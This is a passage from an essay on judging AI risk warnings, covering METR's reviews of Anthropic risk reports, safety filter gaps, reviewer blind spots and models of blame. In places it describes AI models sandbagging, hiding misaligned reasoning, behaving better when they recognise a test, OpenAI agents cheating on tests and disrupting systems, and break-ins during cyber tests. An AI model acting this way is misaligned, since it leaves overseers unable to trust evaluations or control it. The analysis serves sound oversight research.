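| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 |

The best possible advice was a false alarm 64% of the time. The aid with the fewest false alarms was by far the most expensive to follow.

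InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* quotes the researchers as finding a moderate but "significant cry wolf effect", while others have cited the same experiment as evidence that no such effect exists. Both readings have some basis, because very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly did not significantly affect whether people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions.

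Students with a virtual salt budget risk very little, so data on actual deaths are a more serious test. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas of the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. They also found that longer notice saved lives to about the same degree as fewer false alarms did, so forecasters could not expect to reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to give longer notice, or the reverse.

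Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in surveys of about 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether the person had taken protective action after a warning. People did not know the local rate and thought warnings were more accurate than they were. This evidence has weaknesses too. People may misreport what they did, and about 30% of the respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been a false alarm, which left less variation to study. On balance, frequent false alarms probably do make some people less responsive, but researchers have not established by how much. Nobody has shown that the effect carries over to AI, where responding to a warning may require a government to restrict an industry for years, rather than a family to spend ten minutes in the basement.

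### What to write down in advance

A warner who wants to be judged fairly later should record both p₀ and p₁, with a date and a definition of the harm. For example, OpenAI might have written that releasing GPT-6.1 in October carried a 20% chance of the model doing over $1 million of unauthorized damage within six months, or a 2% chance with a named set of extra controls. Critics would then have known how much confidence to hold OpenAI to. The salting experiment suggests that stating such numbers also makes people more likely to heed the warning.

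Since p₀ may never be tested directly, the warner also needs predictions that can be checked even if the precaution works. Someone who thinks criminals will try to misuse a model could predict that its filter will stop at least 50 serious attempts in the first year, while a sceptic might expect fewer than five. The filter's records would then support one prediction over the other without anyone being harmed. A developer could also predict how often the model will exceed its permissions in a sealed test with the safeguards switched off.

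Naming the comparison cases beforehand also helps. If a rival releases a similar model without the precaution, the outcome will be some evidence about p₀, but afterwards each side will be tempted to call that model comparable only if the outcome suits them. For minor harms, a company can create a fair comparison by giving a new safeguard to a random half of its users, but it can't do this with a safeguard against catastrophe, because the other half would be exposed to the catastrophe.

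Finally, the warner should say what result would end the precaution. OpenAI came close to this with its staged release of GPT-2, which let the company look for misuse after each stage before starting the next. But OpenAI did not say beforehand how much misuse would make it stop the release.

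## Reviewing the reasoning in AI risk reports

Most AI risk assessments will never face a decisive test, whether or not anyone takes precautions. Critics can still examine the reasoning, because some companies now publish it. A process-based evaluation of a risk report has six steps:

1. Fix the date of the assessment, and list what the assessors knew by then or could easily have found out.
2. Restate the argument as premises and a conclusion.
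3. Test each premise against the evidence for it.
4. Look for threats that the argument leaves out.
5. Compare the stated confidence with what the evidence can support.
6. Give one verdict on the conclusion and another on its support.

METR's five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports contain examples of all six steps, though METR doesn't number them this way. The October 2026 row in the table relies on *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which summarizes that review as questioning Anthropic's methods while affirming that the risk was low.

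| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's view of it | METR's main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low | Agreed | Opus 4 might do simple misaligned reasoning without showing it |
| March 2026 | Risk from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible | Agreed | Opus 4.6 may recognise tests, which would weaken their results |
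| May 2026 | Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low | Agreed, because of other evidence | Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate |
| October 2026 | Risk from misalignment was low | Agreed | Methods |
| November 2026 | Risk from automated research was low in July | Agreed | The models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold |

METR's agreement in all five cases could mean that Anthropic's ratings were right or that METR is easy to satisfy. The details of METR's complaints give some idea of which is true.

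### Fixing the date and restating the argument

A cut-off date for evidence protects assessors from being judged with hindsight. Anthropic (2025) based its report on Opus 4 largely on evidence up to August 20, when it sent the main draft to reviewers. Its August 2026 report has a cut-off date of July 15.

The date also prevents assessors from getting credit for later repairs. In spring 2026, METR wrote two reviews of each of two Anthropic reports. One covered the report as METR first received it, and the other allowed for corrections that METR had prompted or expected. METR recommended reading the first. Someone who saw only a review of the corrected text would think better of Anthropic's original work than it deserved.

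Restating the argument is easiest with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, which contains eight numbered claims about misalignment. Anthropic divides misalignment into the kinds it knows about, unknown kinds that would appear in many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular contexts. The risk from each is:

expected harm = P(the misalignment exists) × harm if it exists × share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop

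thezvi calls this an accounting identity, meaning that it is true by definition and useful only if someone can measure the parts. It does show where a disagreement matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has widespread hidden misalignment, a 10% chance that this would lead to a catastrophe without safeguards, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail. The risk is then 1 in 2,000.

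We have to estimate the third number assuming that the misalignment exists and nobody has noticed it. Anthropic claims that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case. thezvi disagrees, because people who failed to detect the misalignment would probably fail to stop its effects too. If the safeguards fail 90% of the time, the risk in the example rises to about 1 in 1,100. This change matters less than an error in the 1% estimate, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

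Some premises support many others. Anthropic's first claim is that its models lack strong abilities to act without detection, and Anthropic concedes that several of its other claims would fail if this were false. In 2025, METR complained that Anthropic had not made clear which pieces of evidence would change the conclusion if they turned out to be wrong.

### Testing the premises

For each main claim, METR asks whether Anthropic has presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR itself believes the claim. It then grades each problem as minor, significant or critical. A critical problem is severe enough to threaten the report's main conclusion, and METR found none in its 2025 and May 2026 reviews.

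Some of the problems in 2025 were weak inferences. Anthropic treated the ease of tricking Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR replied that this was barely evidence, since being easy to trick has little to do with ability. Anthropic also argued that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because the company gives weak models fewer opportunities. METR thought such a model might prefer to wait for a better opportunity.

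The most important disagreement was over "instinctual" reasoning. Anthropic relied partly on reading what Opus 4 wrote while working through a problem. METR objected that a model might be able to pursue a bad goal in simple ways without writing anything down. METR still considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4.

These exchanges changed the report before Anthropic published it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. An internal team at Anthropic also checked the facts and wrote a critique. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, written by one of the report's lead authors, says that both groups disagreed with some details or framings but accepted the conclusion.

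The May 2026 review found more serious weaknesses. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to rule out dangerous research abilities. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". That answer covered both a 1% chance and a 45% chance, so the survey could not have shown that the ability was very unlikely, even if all 16 employees had chosen it.

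Five employees at first gave higher answers than the rest. Anthropic contacted them, concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds, and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no".

METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But checking only the alarming answers can bias a survey even if nobody is pressured. Suppose four employees misread the question, and as a result two give answers that are too alarming and two give answers that are too reassuring. If the company contacts only people who gave alarming answers, it corrects the first two mistakes and leaves the others.

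Employees also read at the start of the survey that it was a main input in deciding whether a stricter safety level applied, and it asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording a minor problem and recommended more neutral language, more respondents and an answer option such as "<1% chance".

### Omitted threats and stated confidence

Even if every premise is true, the argument may cover too few dangers. In the May review, METR pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate AI research without fully automating it. For example, models might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before research in other dangerous fields. METR thought the assumption was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

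thezvi makes a broader complaint about Anthropic's August 2026 report, which considers eight routes to a catastrophe through misalignment. They include planting weaknesses in computer code and running a hidden copy of a model inside the company. Nearly all of them require a model to do harm on purpose. Much of the damage at OpenAI that summer was a side effect instead, since agents that wanted to cheat on a test disrupted the company's own systems along the way.

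We learn little about a ninth danger from a list of eight that assessors have dealt with, thezvi argues, if they prepared specifically for those eight, just as a teacher learns little from an exam whose questions the students have already seen. A critic can call any list incomplete, so the complaint would be weak without an example, but one was public before Anthropic published.

Checking the stated confidence can require evidence that only the company has. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97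 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Both versions fit the same data. But a member of the public who read "not yet" would probably infer that the speed-up was well below two, while someone who read the private version might give a 30% or 40% chance that it was already above two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. The review also found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold at the time. These judgments are compatible, because a company should want its models to reach a warning threshold well before they become dangerous.

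METR's estimates were also uncertain. Most of its team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. A critic can't use the estimate to prove that the July models had crossed the threshold, because it describes a later date and measures how fast the models improved rather than how much they sped up the research.

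Reviewers also have to check whether the standard has changed between reports. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, but the August version covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to Constantin, Anthropic said that its models might significantly help relevant people but did not meet the new threshold. The models might have met the old one. thezvi accepts that a company may sometimes have good reasons to loosen a threshold but thinks it should need much stronger ones, especially when a model is about to cross it.

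METR has also used risk terms inconsistently. In its October 2025 review, it called the sabotage risk from Opus 4 "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. Anthropic now uses those terms for different levels of risk.

### Agreeing with an unsupported conclusion

METR's May 2026 verdicts show why reviewers need to judge a report's conclusion separately from the support for it. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk was very low, but it marked itself "uncertain" whether the first claim was enough to establish that the risk was low. If METR had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion.

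METR changed its mind because of two pieces of evidence from outside the report: its own testing, and the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR used this later evidence to judge whether the conclusion was true, not whether Anthropic had argued for it well, so this was not outcome bias.

The later evidence was also stronger than the absence of a catastrophe. Suppose that if Opus 4.6 could automate some field, there was an 80% chance that somebody would have publicly shown this within those months. The lack of such a report would then be five times as likely if the model lacked the ability as if it had it. The absence of a catastrophe over the same months would have had a likelihood ratio close to one.

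### An error found without a disaster

Anthropic's August 2026 report raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. The change corrected for the chance that the arguments were flawed, as Ord and colleagues recommend. thezvi thinks the higher rating is right, and adds that Anthropic's eighth claim would require it anyway, because that claim rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" and a total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts.

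The other revision corrected a factual error. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should have stopped Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. Constantin reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logs that would have revealed the problem.

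The gap was open in February 2026, when Anthropic rated the risk as "very low". Anthropic now says the risk at that time was "low", because the February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". No known attack prompted this change. Nobody knows the true probability that a contractor would have used the gap to make a weapon, but a reviewer can still see that the February assessment left out millions of unfiltered conversations.

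The February assessors seem not to have known about the gap, so it would be unfair to say they hid it. Their mistake was to leave a whole group of users off the list of places where misuse could happen. Anthropic sensibly said that this mistake made it more likely that other, similar problems existed.

Anthropic then looked for misuse by having the model Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything people had typed during those 11 months. The scan marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers out of a model. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served a harmless or a harmful purpose.

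Finding no misuse in 30 transcripts leaves an upper bound of almost 10%, or about 35 of the 378, by the formula for short clean records. The true number may well be zero, but a malicious person could have hidden more easily among the red-teamers than anywhere else, because their job was to ask dangerous questions. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its suppliers. Reading all 378 transcripts would have taken modest extra work.

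Preparing for a review can also expose an error. Anthropic had searched transcripts and found three break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests. In August 2026, while collecting material for METR, the company discovered that this search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in from January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

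### Redactions, vetoes and access

A review is only as good as what the reviewers may see and publish. The terms of METR's reviews have varied a good deal.

| METR's review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | The report, private documents and written answers | Could redact it or veto publication | Nothing |
| October 2026 | The internal report alone | Could redact it or veto publication | Nothing |
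| November 2026 | The private report, internal data and interviews | Could redact private information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Companies redact risk reports mainly because some details could help people misuse a model and others could help competitors. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to comment on its redactions. METR considered how much the company had removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether they outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether the missing passages affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified. It also asked Anthropic to summarise some hidden information about the differences between models, and Anthropic added some of it.

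The November 2026 redactions were much heavier. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but not most of the evidence behind them. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a serious argument from a company that wants the industry to slow down, though the secrecy also protects its business.

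METR has less reason than Anthropic to reach a reassuring conclusion. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses. But it accepts free use of their models and could not do this work without their cooperation.

A veto is worse than a redaction because it can leave no trace. Suppose reviewers reject a company's conclusions in five of ten reviews, and the company blocks those five. The public would see five reviews, all agreeing with the company. Anthropic reduced this danger in the May review by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. The published text was also harsh, so Anthropic did not use its veto to avoid criticism. METR wants future agreements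 to allow redactions but no vetoes.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors have, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

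Anthropic's arrangement seems better suited to finding threats nobody has thought of, because people with broad access can follow a surprising lead. Under OpenAI's terms, a lead may fall outside the agreed scope. But OpenAI's four assessors are less likely to share blind spots than six people from one organisation. A delay could also matter a great deal if staff are already using the model.

METR had broad but incomplete access during its 11-week autumn assessment. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models. Lighter evaluations still follow older terms. For its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) wrote a first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR then approved the final text.

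### Tests that no longer discriminate

Full access is of limited use if the tests can't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026, the model did too well for the results to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5 could reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on the model's poor choices in an open-ended task and on the trend from earlier models, and Anthropic supplied a little more evidence.

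Tests of behaviour have a different weakness, because a model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

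Whether a dangerous model recognises an audit as a test could matter a lot. Suppose a safe model passes the audit 95% of the time. A dangerous model also passes 95% of the time if it recognises the test, but only 20% of the time if it doesn't.

| How often the dangerous model recognises the test | How often it passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass, in favour of "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 4.8 |
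| 43% of the time | 52% | 1.8 |
| Always | 95% | 1.0 |

The real effect may be smaller, since a model that recognises a test does not always behave better because of it. Anthropic could measure the effect by making the model more or less likely to believe it is being tested and comparing its behaviour.

### When reviewers share the assessors' blind spots

An assessor can write a clear, careful report that passes all six steps and still be wrong. Reviewers often come from the same field as the people they review and tend to worry about the same scenarios, so a favourable review may raise public confidence more than it should.

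Suppose a report has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and each of two reviewers would find the flaw half the time. If their chances of finding it are independent, two favourable reviews reduce the probability of a flaw to 2.7%. If the second reviewer always misses what the first one misses, the probability falls only to 5.3%, the same as after a single review.

Reviewers can estimate how many flaws they have missed by working separately and then comparing their lists. Suppose an internal team finds 12 flaws and an outside team finds 10, with 6 in common. The outside team found half of the internal team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 20. The two teams have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain undiscovered. This estimate is too low if the teams share blind spots, because their lists then overlap more and both teams miss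 the same flaws.

The objection applies to every way of judging a forecast of something that has never happened, and looking at outcomes would have revealed even less. The reviewers found a survey that could not support its conclusion, a missing answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no", and a public statement that sounded more certain than the private one. They can be right about mistakes like these even if they are wrong about the overall risk.

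Anthropic has also given Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it whether the draft August report misrepresented or left out anything. After 24 minutes, the model produced a review that noted its conflict of interest and called the section candid. The review also criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fully addressing them. Nobody should rely on a Claude model alone to judge whether Claude models are safe, but this one could read far more of the company's records than a person could in the same time.

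Some errors fall outside the scope of a review. The February report's most embarrassing error concerned biological weapons, and METR had not reviewed those sections, saying it lacks the relevant expertise. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, can demand an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Constantin and thezvi wrote about it.

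Careful reading would probably not have found the gap in the filters. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions METR's review depended on. A similar question about the filters would not have helped, because Anthropic's staff believed the filters were working and would have said so. To find the gap, someone had to send a forbidden request through the contractors' platform and see whether the model answered.

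## How blame changes what assessors report

Anthropic made an honest mistake about its filters. Assessors can also misstate a risk because they fear blame, and whether they overstate or understate it depends on which mistake people punish more.

### A model of blame

Suppose an assessor thinks a harm has probability p and must either warn of it or keep quiet. A miss will bring the assessor an amount of blame M, and a false alarm will bring F. The expected blame is (1 − p) × F for warning and p × M for keeping quiet. An assessor who cares only about blame will therefore warn when:

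p > F / (F + M)

If M is 99 and F is 1, the threshold is 1%. But the assessor may never be blamed for a miss. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the harm comes while the assessor still has the job, and a one in ten chance that anyone then traces it to the assessor's report. The expected blame for a miss falls from 99 to 0.99, and the threshold rises to about 50%.

| Blame for a miss that reaches the assessor | Blame for a false alarm | Assessor warns if the probability is above |
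|---|---|---|
| 999 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% (never warns) |

The best threshold for issuing a warning, from society's point of view, depends on the cost of the precaution and the harm it would prevent. Suppose a warning would lead a company to spend $10 million on a precaution that would prevent $1 billion of harm. The company pays whether or not the harm was coming, so the precaution is worthwhile if the risk is above 1%. An assessor with a 50% threshold would keep quiet about a 20% risk, which saves $10 million at an expected cost of $200 million. But if the harm were only $50 million, society's threshold would be 20%, and an assessor who warned of every risk above 1% would cause a lot of wasteful spending.

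Assessors can report a risk as higher or lower than they believe it is. If a company's rules require extra safeguards above 5%, an assessor who believes the risk is 3% but fears missing a danger can report 6%, and one who believes it is 8% but fears causing a delay can report 4%. Misreporting is even easier with a vague phrase such as "very low".

People also change how much they blame each kind of mistake. Critics blamed US intelligence agencies for failing to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this "accountability ping-pong". In the model, the first scandal raises the blame for a miss (M) and the second raises the blame for a false alarm (F), so the agencies' threshold for warning falls and then rises, even if the evidence about the next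 threat is the same. Tetlock and Mellers want the agencies' critics to agree in advance on measures of accuracy that separate judgments of probability from judgments of value.

### Defensive decisions

The most evidence of over-warning comes from medicine. A doctor who skips a scan and misses a tumour may be sued, but the patient and the insurer bear most of the cost of a needless scan, so F is close to zero for the doctor. Doctors call it defensive medicine when they order tests or treatments mainly to protect themselves.

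*Defensive Medicine in Israel* compares a national survey with earlier ones from three other countries. The table also includes an Egyptian survey, from *Defensive medicine practices and workplace violence among physicians in tertiary healthcare settings*, and an American one, from Mount Sinai's *Vast Majority of Physicians Practice "Defensive Medicine" According to New Physician Survey*.

| Doctors surveyed | Share | What the share measures |
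|---|---|---|
| Australia, general practitioners | 46% | Practise defensive medicine |
| Israel, eight specialties | 60% | Practise it routinely |
| England, general practitioners | 75% | Practise it |
| Pennsylvania, six specialties | 93% | Practise it |
| Zagazig, Egypt, one teaching hospital system | 95% | Did so at least once in their careers |
| United States, 2,416 physicians | 91% | Believe that fear of lawsuits leads doctors to order unneeded tests |

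These figures measure different things, and none of them shows how much care is unnecessary. A doctor who ordered one needless scan in 30 years counts as defensive in the Egyptian survey. The Pennsylvania survey covered specialties with a high risk of lawsuits at a time when malpractice disputes were unusually intense.

Frakes and Gruber (2019) found a better test in the US military's health system. Active-duty patients at military hospitals cannot sue for negligent care, but their dependents can, and so can anyone treated at a civilian hospital. When the military closed a base hospital, some active-duty patients moved to civilian hospitals and gained the right to sue. Frakes and Gruber estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. They call the evidence suggestive, and this kind of study could easily miss a rare harm. The 5% effect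 is much smaller than the figure of 93% of doctors practising defensively might suggest.

The extra tests may be a rational choice for the doctor. Harvard Medical School's *Defensive medicine may lower malpractice risks* describes a study led by Anupam Jena suggesting that they reduce the risk of a lawsuit. An AI company could similarly protect itself by listing every conceivable danger in its risk report. Nobody could then accuse it of leaving one out, but readers would not learn which dangers mattered.

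*C. Y. A* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) reports a survey of 950 managers in a large German public administration. A decision counted as defensive if a manager chose an option that protected the manager over the one that was best for the organisation. On average, managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been defensive. Four-fifths reported at least one, and 17% at least five. The true figures may be higher, because managers received the survey through their superiors, who could have withheld it if they feared embarrassing answers.

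One example in the study is a manager who has already made a decision but hires consultants anyway, so that they can take the blame if it goes wrong. Outside reviews of AI risk reports could serve the same purpose. A company that commissions a review after settling its launch date gets some protection from blame even if the review changes nothing.

Managers made more defensive decisions in teams that responded to failure by looking for a culprit. This is only a correlation between answers on one questionnaire, and unhappy managers may have given gloomy answers to everything. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) provides causal evidence from a separate experiment with 315 managers. They made defensive choices more often in scenarios where staff could not safely admit mistakes and the leader was not authentic. An authentic leader made up for the lack of safety.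 As a first estimate, the researchers put the cost of defensive decisions at 10.8% of the organisation's annual revenue.

### When silence is the safer choice

Fear of blame can also make people take too much risk. Artinger and Gigerenzer give the example of a fund manager before the 2008 financial crisis who thought an investment was overvalued but bought it because everybody else was buying. A manager who loses money along with the whole industry gets little blame, while one who stays out of a rising market has to explain the missing profits every quarter. In the model, F is large and immediate, while M is small because the rest of the industry made the same mistake.

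Politicians have a similar problem with disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Politicians who want votes therefore have a reason to favour relief over preparation. Voters may still care about prevention, but relief cheques are much easier to notice than a flood that did not happen.

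For human extinction, M falls to zero because nobody would be left to assign blame. An assessor who cared only about blame would never warn of it, however likely it was. Real assessors also care about their own lives and other people's, which gives them reasons to warn that are not in the model. But they have to weigh those reasons against the certainty of annoying colleagues whose product they want to delay.

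Nobody else needs to blame a decision-maker for expected outcomes to distort the choice. Lewis and Simmons, in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, argue that people prefer decisions they expect to feel good about afterwards. In one experiment, 403 people imagined paying $10 for extra raffle tickets that turned out to make no difference. They thought better of the purchase if they had won the raffle anyway. Lewis and Simmons describe how much people will pay to improve their chances with this formula:

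willingness to pay = (1 − w) × gain in expected value + w × final expected value

Here w is the weight people put on the result they expect to see. If w is 0.2 and the prize is $10, raising the chance of winning from 80% to 90% is worth $2.60 to them, but raising it from 10% to 20% is worth only $1.20, though both add $1 of expected value. If people treat catastrophes the same way, they will pay less to cut a risk from 90% to 80% than from 20% to 10%, so they will be least willing to pay for precautions when the danger is greatest. This extrapolates from raffles, and a real chance of death might change how people think.

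### Accountability for process or for results

An organisation can try to correct these distortions by changing what its assessors have to answer for. It can require them to justify how they reached a judgment (process accountability) or hold them responsible only for whether it was right (outcome accountability).

Most early laboratory studies favoured process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) had people make probability judgments. Some expected an interview about their methods (process accountability), while others could earn a bonus for good results (outcome accountability). Those who expected the interview were better calibrated. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, because it adds pressure without advice on how to succeed.

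Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review this and similar experiments and doubt that the results apply to real organisations. Participants in most of them did not know what the evaluators considered a good method, so they had to think carefully enough to satisfy anyone. Employees usually do know what their evaluators want, and can follow the approved procedure even when it is bad. A company that knows its reviewers' checklist could likewise write its risk report to fit. An interview may also make participants feel respected in a way a cash bonus does not, which could explain part of the difference in the experiments.

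Later results are mixed. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability consistently improved judgments in simple tasks, where each clue can be weighed separately, but not in complex ones, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports a null result.

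The largest test took place in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored. For ten months in 2014 and 2015, 1,850 people answered up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All of them took the same 90-minute training, and the organisers then randomly assigned how they would be judged:

- The outcome group received only accuracy scores.
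- The process group received scores for good practice. Half of each score came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of the written reasons.
- The hybrid group's scores gave equal weight to accuracy and practice.

| Group | Brier score of the group's average forecast (0 is best, 2 is worst) | Share of readings after which the reader changed a forecast |
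|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The outcome group's lead over the process group grew over the season, which suggests that forecasters in the outcome group were learning from their results. Individual forecasters in the hybrid group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group. A comparison group with no accountability scored 0.41, but the organisers had not assigned people to it at random.

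The process group wrote the most persuasive explanations, even though its forecasts were the least accurate of the three groups'. When readers changed a forecast after reading one of its explanations, they usually improved it, by about as much as readers of the other groups' explanations did. But a reader who judged forecasters by how convincing they sounded would have picked the least accurate group. Someone who compares two companies' risk reports this way could make the same mistake.

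The outcome group's questions resolved about three times a month, an advantage that assessors of AI catastrophes lack. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, found that accountability generally did not improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse. Forecasting AI catastrophes is probably both highly random and politically charged. Companies could still hold assessors accountable for their results on questions that resolve quickly, such as how a model will do on next month's tests, and for their process on the rest.

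### Why results should still count

A fair employer should give results some weight, even though a good process can end badly. In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström showed that pay should depend on any signal that adds information about a worker's effort to what the employer already knows, a result called the informativeness principle. An accident is such a signal if careless assessors miss more dangers than careful ones do.

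Suppose an accident follows 1 in 1,000 of a careful assessor's reports and 1 in 100 of a careless one's, and that care takes an extra $10,000 of work per report. An employer who can observe only accidents needs a penalty large enough to make care worthwhile:

penalty = $10,000 / (0.01 − 0.001) ≈ $1.1 million

A reviewer who catches careless work half the time, and wrongly faults careful work 5% of the time, could do the same job with a much smaller one:

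penalty = $10,000 / (0.50 − 0.05) ≈ $22,000

Either penalty costs a careful assessor about $1,100 per report on average. But few assessors could pay a $1.1 million penalty, and many would refuse a job in which every report carried a small chance of financial ruin, so reviewing the process is the more practical way to encourage care when harms are rare.

Even then, the principle allows the employer to take accidents into account. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to accidents, an accident after a clean review still multiplies the odds that the assessor was careless by ten. The accident would add no information only if the employer already knew everything the assessor had done. Participants in the surgery experiments had roughly that much knowledge, so their use of the outcome was a bias. An accident-free report is only 0.9% more likely from a careful assessor than from a careless one,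 so it justifies almost no bonus.

Baron and Hershey accept that it generally makes sense to punish people more for worse consequences, because the severity of a harm is a clue to how negligent they were. A simple rule may also set a clearer precedent for others. These are arguments about incentives, and following them lets some careful people suffer for bad luck. That is a serious harm if the penalty is severe, as it was for the Italian earthquake scientists who faced a criminal trial.

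### Contests with one winner

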